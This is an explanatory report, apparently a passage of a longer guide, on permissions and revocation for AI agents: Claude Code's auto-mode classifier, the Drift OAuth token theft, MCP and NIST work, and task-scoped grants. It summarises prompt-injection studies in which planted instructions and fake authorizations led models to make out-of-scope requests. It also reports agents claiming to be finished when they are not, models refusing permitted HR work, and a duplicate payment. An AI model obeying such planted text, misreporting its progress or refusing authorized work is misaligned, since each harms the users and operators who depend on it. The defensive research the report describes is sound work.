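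Under Anthropic's current rules for auto mode, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code does not save the restriction as a rule, so it may disappear when the program condenses older messages in a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a saved deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

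Auto mode also controls some release actions. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and the merging of pull requests that no human has approved. In March it also blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, but the current defaults allow them. At a company that deploys whatever reaches the main branch, an agent can therefore release code without a person's approval. A team can restore the prompt for pushes in auto mode by adding an "ask" rule, but the rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss a push written in an unusual way. Branch protection on the server that hosts the code applies however the command is written.

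### Learning from past decisions

Anthropic's classifier applies a policy to each action. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict each user's decisions. They showed 205 participants scenarios in which a personal assistant might share their data, for example by giving credit card details to a travel-booking tool. They then built a permission assistant that combines a language model, which uses the user's earlier answers, with a method that uses the choices of similar users.

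The assistant's predictions matched the participants' decisions in 85.1% of cases. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries raised it by 10.8%. At a stricter confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the assistant left 74.1% of cases undecided.

An assistant with 85.1% accuracy would make about 149 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. At the stricter threshold, it would decide only 259 cases, get about 15 of them wrong, and send the other 741 back to the user. That would remove about a quarter of the prompts, a modest relief for someone who already approves too many without reading them.

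Accuracy here means agreement with the user, who may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. An assistant that learns from a tired user's approvals would repeat them faster, with no chance for the user to reconsider. It would also treat earlier approvals as evidence of what the user wants now, the same inference that caused some of the errors by Anthropic's classifier. The study concerned data sharing, so its accuracy figures may not apply to coding commands, where a small change in arguments can make a harmless command destructive.

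### Careless consent and outdated consent

Frequent prompts are known to make users approve commands carelessly and to tempt them to choose "always". The second effect is worse because "always" allows every later match without anyone looking at it, so a careless choice can do damage more than once. Anthropic reports that many users had set up very broad rules in Manual mode for convenience. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, but Claude Code restores them when the user leaves Auto mode.

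When people see fewer prompts, they have fewer chances to notice that an old permission no longer makes sense. Auto mode does not solve this, because Claude Code checks saved rules before it runs the classifier. A narrow rule saved last year can therefore let a command through without review by a person or the classifier.

One way to avoid both problems is to limit what the agent can reach, so that fewer actions need consent. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that normally confines the agent to the current workspace and starts with network access off. Codex also has an automatic reviewer. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before they teach the reviewer to approve more. Anthropic regards sandboxing as safe but laborious, because every new capability needs configuration and many tasks require network access.

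A coding assistant can also be set to deny any action that would otherwise need a prompt. Claude Code has a mode for this, which suits unattended automated jobs. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of repeated prompts, points out that the agent may then leave work unfinished because it needed an answer. For an unattended job, unfinished work is usually better than an unwanted release.

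Saved permissions would also be safer if they expired, but none of the three products appears to offer this. If a developer had 20 saved rules that each lapsed after 30 days, renewing them all would take 20 prompts a month, or about one per working day, and any rule the developer no longer used would disappear. For now, developers can delete a project's rules when the project closes. Codex users can also write rules in the project's own folder, so that a permission for one project does not apply to the next.

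## The Drift token theft and how delegated access is revoked

A developer can delete a rule saved in a coding assistant because it is stored in a file on their own computer. But when a company connects an agent to an outside service, the agent's vendor often holds the credential on its own servers, and the company may never see it. In August 2025, thieves used such credentials to copy data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records.

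### The theft

The customer records were in Salesforce, where many businesses store their contacts, sales and support cases. Drift used its account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud hosting company, to store the tokens for accessing its customers' Salesforce data.

The break-in began months before the data theft. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March through June 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, they also got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not say how they entered the GitHub account.

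The main account of what the thieves did next is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group. It dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The thieves counted the records in each company's Salesforce system and exported large volumes of them. They then searched the exported data for other credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. On August 20, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

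Drift also held tokens for other services. When Google published its findings on August 26, Salesloft believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. Two days later, Google confirmed that on August 9 a thief had used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens too, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The thief could read only the accounts that somebody had connected to Drift, and no others at the same company, so the tokens' narrow scope limited the damage.

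Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March* lists Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Google among the victims, but Larsen and colleagues write that Google was never a Drift customer.

The thieves were people using an agent's access, and none of these accounts describes the agent as misbehaving. Google's list of warning signs includes requests from ordinary scripting tools and from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The thieves could send Drift's tokens to Salesforce without involving the chat agent, so better instructions or training for its model would not have stopped them.

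### How delegated access works

Drift's customers had used OAuth to give it delegated access, which does not require handing over a password. Suppose the lamp company connects a chat agent to its customer database:

1. The agent's program sends an administrator's browser to the database's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The server shows which scopes the program wants, and the administrator consents.
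2. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The program exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token as well.
3. The program attaches the access token to each request for data.
4. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Nobody has to consent again.
5. Somebody cancels the grant, and the authorization server refuses any further renewal.

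A program sends the access token with every request, so the token has many chances to leak and should be short-lived. The program sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so a longer lifetime is less risky. But the program has to store both, and a thief who reaches that storage can take both. The Drift thieves took both kinds of token, according to The Hacker News.

In the next table, two thieves break into the chat agent's vendor. One copies only the access token, which lasts one hour. The other also copies the refresh token, which lasts 90 days.

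| Time | Event | Thief with the access token only | Thief with both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 9:00 | The administrator consents | No access yet | No access yet |
| Day 3, 9:10 | The thieves copy the tokens; the server issued the current access token at 9:00 | Can read the data | Can read the data |
| Day 3, 10:00 | That access token expires | Locked out after 50 minutes | Renews and carries on |
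| Day 12, 14:00 | The second thief renews again | Locked out | Has a new token, good until 15:00 |
| Day 12, 14:10 | The company cancels the grant | Locked out | Cannot renew, but may still be able to read the data |
| Day 12, 15:00 | The last access token expires | Locked out | Locked out |

If the company had noticed nothing, the second thief could have kept access until day 90. Those roughly 87 days are about 2,500 times as long as the first thief's 50 minutes. The one-hour limit gives almost no protection against someone who can renew access.

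Some refresh tokens never expire, or get a new expiry date with each renewal. The agent then has permanent access, even though every access token it presents is less than an hour old. A company therefore has to classify the access by when the grant ends rather than by how long each access token lasts.

### Why revocation can take effect late

The 50 minutes between 14:10 and 15:00 on day 12 come from the way many services check tokens. A self-contained access token includes its scope, its expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. The database verifies the signature, checks the expiry time and answers the request without contacting the authorization server, so it still accepts an unexpired token after somebody cancels the grant.

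A one-hour token can keep working for up to an hour after access is cancelled. If the program renews only when a token expires, and the cancellation comes at a random moment, the token works for another 30 minutes on average. But a thief can renew every few minutes and so always hold a nearly new token. A company dealing with a theft should therefore plan for the full hour, which is long enough to export a great many records.

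Using five-minute tokens would cut the longest delay to five minutes, but each connection would need 12 renewals an hour. Alternatively, the database can check the token with the authorization server on every request. Revocation then takes effect at once, but each request is slower and the agent can't use the database whenever the authorization server is down. A company could reasonably accept an hour's delay for a product catalog and require a check on every request for payments.

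### A revocation checklist

The order of the steps matters most when someone else may be using the tokens, but the same order works when a customer stops using a product for routine reasons.

1. Stop renewal by revoking the refresh tokens at the authorization server. If the company starts with the access tokens instead, a thief can replace each one as fast as the company cancels it.

2. Cancel the grant, including any record of the earlier consent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes authorization servers that store a first consent in a browser cookie and skip the question the next time. If that record survives, a program that has lost its tokens may get new ones without anyone making a fresh decision.

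3. End open sessions. Some services start a session after they accept a token, and the session may last longer than the token. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts for this reason. If the service can cancel access tokens that are still running, cancel them now. Otherwise, the company has to wait for the last one to expire, or block the agent's account in the meantime.

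4. Deal with copies, and with tokens for other services. The agent may have stored data that contains passwords or keys, and cancelling its own access does nothing to those. Google told Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for such secrets, for example by looking for "AKIA", the letters that begin a long-term AWS key, and to replace any they found. The agent may also have used its access to obtain separate tokens elsewhere, each with a grant of its own to cancel. At Drift, the email tokens were still awaiting revocation after Salesloft and Salesforce had dealt with the Salesforce ones.

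5. Test that access fails. Try to renew with the old refresh token, then try a harmless read with the old access token, and repeat the read after the longest possible delay. An "insufficient scope" error does not count as a pass, because the token may still work for something else.

6. Record which grant ended, who cancelled it and why, when the agent last used it, and when the test failed. Keep the service's logs as well. The Drift thieves deleted the query jobs they had run in Salesforce, but the logs survived, and companies could still use them to look for evidence of what the thieves had read.

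A company can do the first two steps quickly only if it knows which grants exist. Google therefore advised Drift's customers to review every outside service connected to their Drift account. Recording each grant when it begins would save that work during an emergency.

### Rotating a key and uninstalling an app

People often do something that resembles revocation and assume that the access has ended.

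| Action | What it ends | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a grant | The agent's permission and its ability to renew | Self-contained access tokens until they expire, and data already copied |
| Rotating a key | The old secret, once the service stops accepting it | The grant itself, which the agent can now use with the new secret |
| Uninstalling an app | The program on a device or in an account | The grant, and the tokens on the vendor's servers |

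Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one. It suits access that somebody still needs, such as an AWS key that was exposed in a stolen support case but that the company's website still uses. It is the wrong remedy for an agent the company no longer needs, because the agent's program may receive the new key. It also fails to stop a thief who can still read the place where the program stores its keys.

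Some services cancel the grant when a user uninstalls the app, while others only remove the program. In the Drift case, the companies treated cancelling the grant and removing the app as separate jobs. Salesforce revoked the tokens and removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

The difference matters for former customers, because a company that lets a subscription lapse without cancelling the grant is as exposed as a current customer for as long as the vendor keeps working tokens. Google's account does not establish whether any victims had already stopped using Drift, but some could easily have done so. The end of a contract should therefore trigger the checklist, even if nobody suspects a theft.

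### Expiry and revocation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Railway used for its agent connection. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, adopts OAuth for connections over the web, but authorization is optional. The specification does not cover tool servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the agent's program. These servers take their credentials from the machine's settings, which could include a key that never expires.

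For web connections, the specification requires the agent's program to send the token with every request, and the server to reject any token that is invalid, expired or issued for a different server. If the server needs data from a third service, it must get a separate token from that service's own authorization server and may not pass on the one it received. These rules prevent a token stolen from one server from working at another. Because the two tokens are separate, cancelling the agent's access to the MCP server does not necessarily cancel the server's access to the third service, which is one reason for the fourth step of the checklist.

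The requirements on token lifetime are looser. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify how short. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token and how long it lasts. For programs that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop apps, the server must replace the refresh token at each renewal. If a thief and the real program both try to renew with the same token, the second attempt fails, which is a sign that the token was copied. This requirement probably would not apply to a vendor like Drift, which runs its agent on its own servers.

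Neither document sets out a procedure for revocation. A grant would be cancelled at the authorization server, and the MCP specification does not cover how that server works. Implementers therefore have to decide who may cancel a grant, whether active access tokens stop working immediately, and how users find the grants they have made. They can use OAuth's optional extension for revoking tokens, but a product can comply with the MCP specification without giving users a way to revoke access.

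The specification also lets access grow during a job. When an agent's token lacks the scopes an operation needs, the server lists the missing ones, and the agent's program requests a new token. The program should ask for everything it had requested before plus the new scopes, so it does not lose permissions it still needs. If the lamp company's agent starts by reading orders and later needs to issue one refund, its next token covers both. The procedure has no step for giving up the refund permission afterward.

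Broad tokens are also harder to revoke. *Security Best Practices* warns that cancelling a token with very wide privileges interrupts every workflow that depends on it. A manager who knows that revocation will stop the whole sales team's tools is likely to put it off. Separate grants for separate jobs would let the company cancel one without interrupting the others, but would mean more consent screens.

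Long-running work is a reason to let access last longer. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that agents may continue long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens particularly useful to them. The new specification explains how programs can request these tokens, but not how users can find out when their consent will end. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft extension to OAuth, would have the authorization server report when both the refresh token and the user's authorization expire. A program could then warn a user that a connection ends on Friday, or show that it has no end date.

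### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent much of 2026 asking how companies should identify agents and control their access. A February concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to handle revocation and how to issue and update agents' keys. It also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. If the identity ended with the task, a company could remove all of the agent's access at once, provided that every service learned of the change.

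For that last part, the paper suggests SCIM, an existing standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. A company could use it to remove an agent from ten services at once, as it does for a departing employee. But SCIM manages identities and does not authorize anything. Removing an account may not cancel tokens already issued to it. That depends on the service, so the company would still have to test each one.

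NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, was more definite about lifetimes. It criticizes the habit of giving agents long-lived keys and argues that an agent that exists only briefly should have equally short-lived credentials. It also recommends tokens tied to a second key, the protection against theft that Silverlock describes. This would have helped against the Drift thieves only if the second key had been out of their reach. In October, Booth (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

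In September, NIST (2026) finalized more general guidelines for government agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the recommendations cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Guidance tailored to AI agents would come later, according to the consultancy KPMG's summary of the earlier draft.

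The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, responded in the spring to a related NIST request about agent security. It argued that many of the risks come from poor governance, including "weak revocation paths", rather than from flaws in token formats or encryption. The Drift case fits that description, because Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens as valid until somebody cancelled them.

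NIST's next step is a demonstration project, which was still being planned in November. The concept paper proposes starting with agents inside enterprises, where a company can see and control more of what they do, and leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. A product like Drift falls between the two, because its customers trusted it but could not inspect the servers that held their tokens.

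## Granting access for a single task and taking it back

If a company records each grant of access when it begins, it can find the grant when the work is over. Task-based authorization ties each grant to a task, so software can remove the access when the task ends. An agent starts with no permissions and receives the ones its task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this approach for high-stakes work, with access that lasts only as long as the immediate task and is revoked automatically.

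Access control described as task-based doesn't always limit access to a single task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds shared infrastructure for agents, explains that the project's Task-Based Access Control currently enforces standing authority, and that authority bound to a task is still under design. OpenFGA, an open-source system for storing and checking permissions, already supports grants that belong to one task.

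### How OpenFGA represents a task

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* treats a task as an object in a database, like a user or a folder. Each permission is a record of who has it, what it allows, and what it applies to. For example, one record might allow task 1 to call the tool that sends Slack messages, and another might allow task 2 to use that tool for a single Slack channel.

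The application that runs the agent creates the task and links it to an agent and a session. It can then attach a permission at any of three levels:

| What the user chooses | What holds the permission | Class of access |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for this task | The task | Temporary |
| "Allow this for this session" | Every task in the session | Conversation-scoped |
| "Always allow this" | Every task of that agent, in any session | Permanent |

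A record can also carry a condition. The guide gives an expiry condition, which allows calls only for a set time after the grant, and a call limit, which allows only a set number of calls. Each record holds one condition, so a developer who wants both limits has to write a condition that tests both.

The application has to count the calls, because OpenFGA does not. It sends the current count with each check, so it must store the count where the agent cannot change it. It must also update the count before handling another call, or two simultaneous calls could both be allowed when only one remains.

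The guide's simplest version lets any agent that presents a task's identifier use that task's permissions. A stricter version also requires the calling agent to be linked to the task. For this to work, the tool's server must verify which agent is calling rather than rely on the name the agent gives, because an agent could give another agent's name.

OpenFGA only returns yes or no, so the server must query it before every call and refuse the call when the answer is no. A credential that reaches the database directly, like the token the PocketOS agent found in a file, would bypass this check.

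### One grant from request to refusal

Suppose the lamp company's writing agent needs sales figures. At 9:00 on Monday the application creates a task and links it to the agent. At 9:01 it gives the task permission to call the sales query at most twice within ten minutes. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the user had chosen "always allow" instead, with the same check on which agent is calling.

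| Time | Event | Grant for the task | "Always allow" grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:02 | The writing agent queries the sales data | Allowed | Allowed |
| 9:03 | Another agent presents the same task identifier | Refused, because the task belongs to the writing agent | Refused, for the same reason |
| 9:04 | The writing agent corrects the date range and queries again | Allowed | Allowed |
| 9:05 | The writing agent tries a third query | Refused, because it has used both calls | Allowed |
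| 9:06 | The application closes the task and deletes the task's records | The grant is gone | The grant remains |
| 9:07 | The writing agent tries again under the old task | Refused | Refused, because the old task no longer belongs to the agent |
| Tuesday | The writing agent starts a new task, on packaging, and queries the sales data | Refused, because nobody has granted it for this task | Allowed |

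The "always allow" grant belongs to the agent, so deleting the records of one task leaves it in place. The grant appears to have ended at 9:07, but it takes effect again when the next task starts.

Task grants depend on cleanup too. OpenFGA instructs developers to have their application delete all of a task's records when the task completes. If the lamp company's application crashed at 9:06, the records would remain, but the expiry condition would still block any call from 9:11 onwards. A grant therefore needs an expiry time even if the application normally deletes it earlier.

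The agent cannot publish the page under this task because no record allows it to. After the release is approved, the application could allow the agent to call the publishing tool once, for one web address. To tie the approval to the page's content, the application would also need a condition that checks the page against a fingerprint of the approved version.

Task permissions also don't replace other limits. OpenFGA advises checking separately that the user has access to the resource, so that an agent cannot do more for a person than the person could do alone. OpenFGA's *Agents as Principals* adds that a company should restrict what an agent can do in any task. For example, the writing agent might never be allowed to issue refunds, even if somebody mistakenly includes them in a task.

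### When a task is over

A task can end in five ways, and each leaves different access to remove.

| How the task ends | How the application can tell | What should happen to the access |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The result exists and meets the conditions set at the start | Delete every grant for the task |
| Failure | The tool or the agent reports an error that it cannot recover from | Delete the grants; a retry gets new ones |
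| Cancellation | The user or an administrator stops the task | Delete the grants at once, without waiting for the agent |
| Timeout | The clock passes the limit set at the start | Delete the grants and look for work still running |
| Changed instructions | The user changes the goal or a limit | Delete the grants that depended on the old instruction and keep the others |

Completion is the hardest of these for software to recognize. An agent may report that it has finished when it has not, or keep working on a page that was good enough an hour ago. Reporting too early is the safer mistake, because the agent loses access and has to ask again, whereas an agent that never reports completion keeps its access. The application can therefore end access when the agent reports that it has finished, but it also needs a time limit in case the agent never does.

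Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines states for long-running operations that an application could use as signals. An operation is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, and the last three are final. But these states describe one request to one server, so the sales query may be complete while the work on the lamp page still has hours left.

Cancellation in the protocol is also cooperative. The server acknowledges the request but does not have to stop, so the operation may still complete. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested how six frameworks for building agents handle stopping and found similar gaps. It found that LangGraph.js acknowledges a cancellation but the tool's effect still happens afterwards, and that CrewAI shows a timeout error only after the work that exceeded the limit has finished.

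An agent's work may continue elsewhere after the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that places a message in another company's queue. The user then cancels the task, the agent's process exits and an administrator revokes its token. The queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still act on it. For the lamp company, the message might be an announcement that a mail service will send to retailers in ten minutes.

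| Signal | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Work already under way, and work passed to others |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and remote work |
| The server revokes a token | That token no longer works, once the revocation takes effect | Other tokens obtained with it, and operations already accepted |

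Zhu and Wang propose first retiring the task's authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new access under it. Then, at the point where an action would take effect, each outside service rejects anything that still relies on the retired authority. The protocol must account for every message in transit before it certifies that the task can have no further effects. If evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate" rather than success.

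In their small test suite, the scheduled action still went through in two runs with only a cancellation, and in one run where the central record retired the authority but the service did not check it. The service's check blocked the action in both runs that included it, and also worked after a restart and against an outdated process. The suite tested the mechanism under controlled conditions, and the certificate covers only participating services. If a mail service offered no way to query or block queued messages, the result would be indeterminate.

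### Unexpired tokens for finished tasks

Setting an expiry time means guessing how long a task will take. Suppose nine runs in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 25. A timer that never interrupts a run must allow at least 25 minutes, which leaves 21 minutes of unnecessary access after most runs. A 5-minute timer would reduce that to 1 minute but would interrupt one run in ten.

The service that receives the token usually cannot correct the guess, because the token does not record whether the task is still open. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, a draft extension to OAuth, notes that every token can be valid and every request within scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the approved task. OAuth's existing option for detailed requests does not solve this. *Mission Bound OAuth Profile* explains that two tokens issued ten minutes apart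 for the same task share no reference to it, so nobody can look up the task and cancel both.

McGuinness's draft would add a lasting record of the approved task and tie later tokens to it. OpenFGA achieves a similar result by keeping the decision out of the token. The server checks the task's permissions at each call, so after the application deletes the records granting them, the server refuses the next call unless it reuses an earlier result.

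### Paused work, subagents, follow-up and cleanup

An agent often has to wait for someone. The writing agent might finish a draft on Monday and need a photograph that arrives on Thursday. Keeping its access open until then would give it 72 hours of access for perhaps ten minutes of work. It is better to let the grants lapse during the pause, then check that somebody still wants the work before issuing new ones, since the company might have dropped the lamp by Thursday. *Sessions Are Not Missions* compares a session to a checkpoint, which records where to resume, and the task to a work order, which alone establishes whether the agent may resume.

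Agents also delegate parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. OpenFGA lets developers either share the existing task with a subagent, which gives it all of the task's permissions, or create a new task with fewer permissions. The narrower task is safer while the work is under way, but it is easier to forget because deleting the parent task's records does not delete its own. The guide's examples do not record which task created which, so a developer who uses narrower tasks should add that link and delete the records of all the linked tasks together.

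Scheduled follow-ups need separate handling because they happen after the task is over. If the manager asks the agent to check the lamp's sales again in 30 days, the application can store the request and, on that day, create a new task with its own ten-minute grant. It should also confirm that the manager still works at the company and still has access to the figures. Storing the original token instead would turn a short task into month-long access.

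Finally, cleanup may also need access. If the agent copied sales figures into a temporary file, somebody has to delete the file, but the agent has just lost its permissions. After deleting the working grants, the application can create a short cleanup task that is allowed to delete only the files on a list made during the work. Leaving all the permissions in place until cleanup finishes would give the agent more access than cleanup requires, and it could keep that access if cleanup fails. An ordinary program can do the cleanup without a language model, since it only has to go through the list.

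### When the user changes the instructions

Changed instructions rarely end a whole task. If the manager tells the writing agent to use customer reviews instead of sales figures, the agent should lose permission to query sales data, but there is no reason to remove its access to the project folder. The application needs a way to work out which permissions depended on the old instruction.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a map of these dependencies. The map records what the user has authorized, facts from reliable sources, and conclusions drawn from the two. When one item changes, the software invalidates only the items that depend on it.

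Their example is a booking for two passengers, A and B. The user sets a limit of $100, and the quoted fare for B is $80, so the software may book it. The user then moves B to Saturday, which invalidates B's flight and quote but leaves A's booking alone. The Saturday fare is $120, so the software asks whether the user wants to raise B's limit. It does not ask about A again or treat the earlier approval as covering the new price.

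The graph also separates approval of an action from approval of its consequences. Using a $500 nonrefundable certificate to pay a $348 fare loses $152. Approval to pay with the certificate does not cover the loss, so the software requests separate approval for it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with another model playing the customer. The agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 of 492 runs (15%) without the graph and in 8 (1.6%) with it. They usually completed at least as many tasks with the graph as without it, although one model completed slightly fewer retail tasks (85.1% against 87.7%).

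A second test changed permissions or facts just before an action and compared several methods of responding. Each method could obtain up to four missing approvals or facts.

| What the software did after a change | Cases with an unsafe action | Cases completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the old approval without checking for changes | 702 | 25.0% |
| Cancelled all earlier authority | 0 | 37.5% |
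| Cancelled only what depended on the change | 0 | 91.7% |

Cancelling every approval was as safe as cancelling selectively, but the software used up its four requests on approvals that the change had not affected. With real users, these needless requests would also contribute to approval fatigue. However, selective cancelling relies on developers recording the dependencies correctly. If nobody records that a fare depends on the travel date, the old approval stays valid after the date changes.

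### Predicting what a task needs

OpenFGA stores and checks permissions, but a person or other software has to decide which ones a task should get. Asking a person each time would bring back the prompts that coding assistants are trying to reduce. Software could infer the permissions from the user's request, but Hingnikar and Aguiar, of OpenFGA and the login company Auth0, caution in their talk *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring intent is not a solved problem.

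Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well a small model could predict which permissions a work request needs. The data set has 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

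To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The weights of the 15 permissions total 31, which is the exposure when an agent holds all of them for every task. Noyan then calculated how much of that total each method removed.

| Method | Weight removed, of 31 | Share of exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits based on the department's role | 8.65 | 27.9% |
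| Task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role limits and task classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from the classifier. Role limits add little because an engineer's role covers everything engineers ever do, and any single task needs only a small part of it. They added 0.2 percentage points to the classifier's result, which was not a real gain because they removed permissions that two tasks needed.

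That points to a weakness in the measure, which also improves when the system wrongly refuses access. A system that granted nothing would remove 100% of the exposure and complete no work. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and adding the role limits raised this to 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a limit of under 10% and a minimum precision, and no version met both. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%, still above the limit.

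The classifier less often made the opposite mistake of granting too much access. The permissions it granted had an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53, or about a ninth, was unnecessary. Permission to read a database accounted for a third of that excess risk. Noyan attributes this partly to how the permissions are defined, since a single "read database" permission covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Even a better classifier could not grant access to only the harmless tables until the company split that permission.

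Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary access. Which model is better depends on what happens after a refusal. If the agent can ask a person for the missing permission, a 21% rate means about one interruption in every five tasks, far fewer than if it asked at every step. If the agent works unattended, about a fifth of its tasks fail.

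All 600 requests were legitimate, so the study does not show how the classifier would handle an attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker altered the task description. It should therefore read only the user's request, before the agent opens any outside documents.

### Scope that a service enforces

A service can enforce a task's scope, or a prompt can state the scope and rely on the model to comply. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested enforcement by a service. In each of 128 scenarios, a model received an ordinary task involving files, calendars, mail or payments, then read a text containing a planted malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted that same request under four kinds of authorization, so any difference in the result came from the authorization and not from chance variation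 in the model.

| Authorization | What the service checked | Harmful requests that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | That the token was valid | 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model |
| Scoped token | Also that the task allowed this action on this resource | 0 |
| Sender-bound token | Also that the request came from the program holding a second key | 0 |
| External policy check | The same action and resource limits, in a separate program | 0 |

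The five models made a total of 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 ran and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. The scoped services refused all 2,054 without refusing any request that the task permitted. The models were misled just as often in every condition, but this had no effect when access was scoped.

The broad token also included a task name and an expiry time. Neither prevented the harm, because the service did not check whether the task allowed the request. Recording a task in a token is useful for an audit, but does not by itself restrict what the token can be used for.

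A correctly working check should produce a result of zero, and Hagverdiyev treats the result that way. The researcher supplied the correct scope for every task, so the test does not cover mistakes in choosing the scope. The main experiment did not include a stolen token or a complicated policy, so it could not show any advantage of the sender-bound token or the external check over the scoped token. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the 8.9% to 37.8% range does not apply to leading models.

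An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its scope. In an earlier pilot, a model made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both because each was the right type of action on the right account. OpenFGA's call limit would have stopped the second if the task had been limited to one payment.

### Scope stated in a prompt

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stay within a scope that they can read. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request, such as sending a client's contact list to a colleague, and differ only in whether the model is authorized to carry it out. A model passes a pair only if it acts when authorized and refuses when not, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

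The researchers tested ten leading models under several conditions. In the basic one, the models received no information about authorization, as in the four open-source agent systems that Siu and colleagues examined. In others, the prompt listed the session's permitted scopes and told the model to refuse anything else, and sometimes also labelled the author of each document. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the system running the agent blocked every unauthorized call.

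| Condition | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 59.9% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Scope list in the prompt | 16.7% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Scope list and author labels | 14.5% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| Scope list, author labels and enforcement | 0% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

Stating the scope helped a great deal, but the models still carried out about one unauthorized request in six, which is too many for a payment system. Results also varied widely between models. With all the information in the prompt, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98% to 100% of unauthorized requests, while Grok 4.20 refused only 32%. A company that relies on the prompt would therefore have to retest its restrictions whenever it changed models.

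Enforcement removes unauthorized actions but cannot make a model do permitted work. In every condition, the models failed 37% to 39% of authorized requests. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures and found that in 22% the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, for example because it was HR data, even though the user had permission. In another 12%, the model claimed an authorization was missing when the system had not indicated that. Some failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns.

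Siu and colleagues ran the tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. But even a model that always obeyed the list could be misled by a false one. When the researchers placed invented authorizations inside documents, the models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs. Such authorizations wouldn't affect a service that keeps its own list, because it never reads the document.

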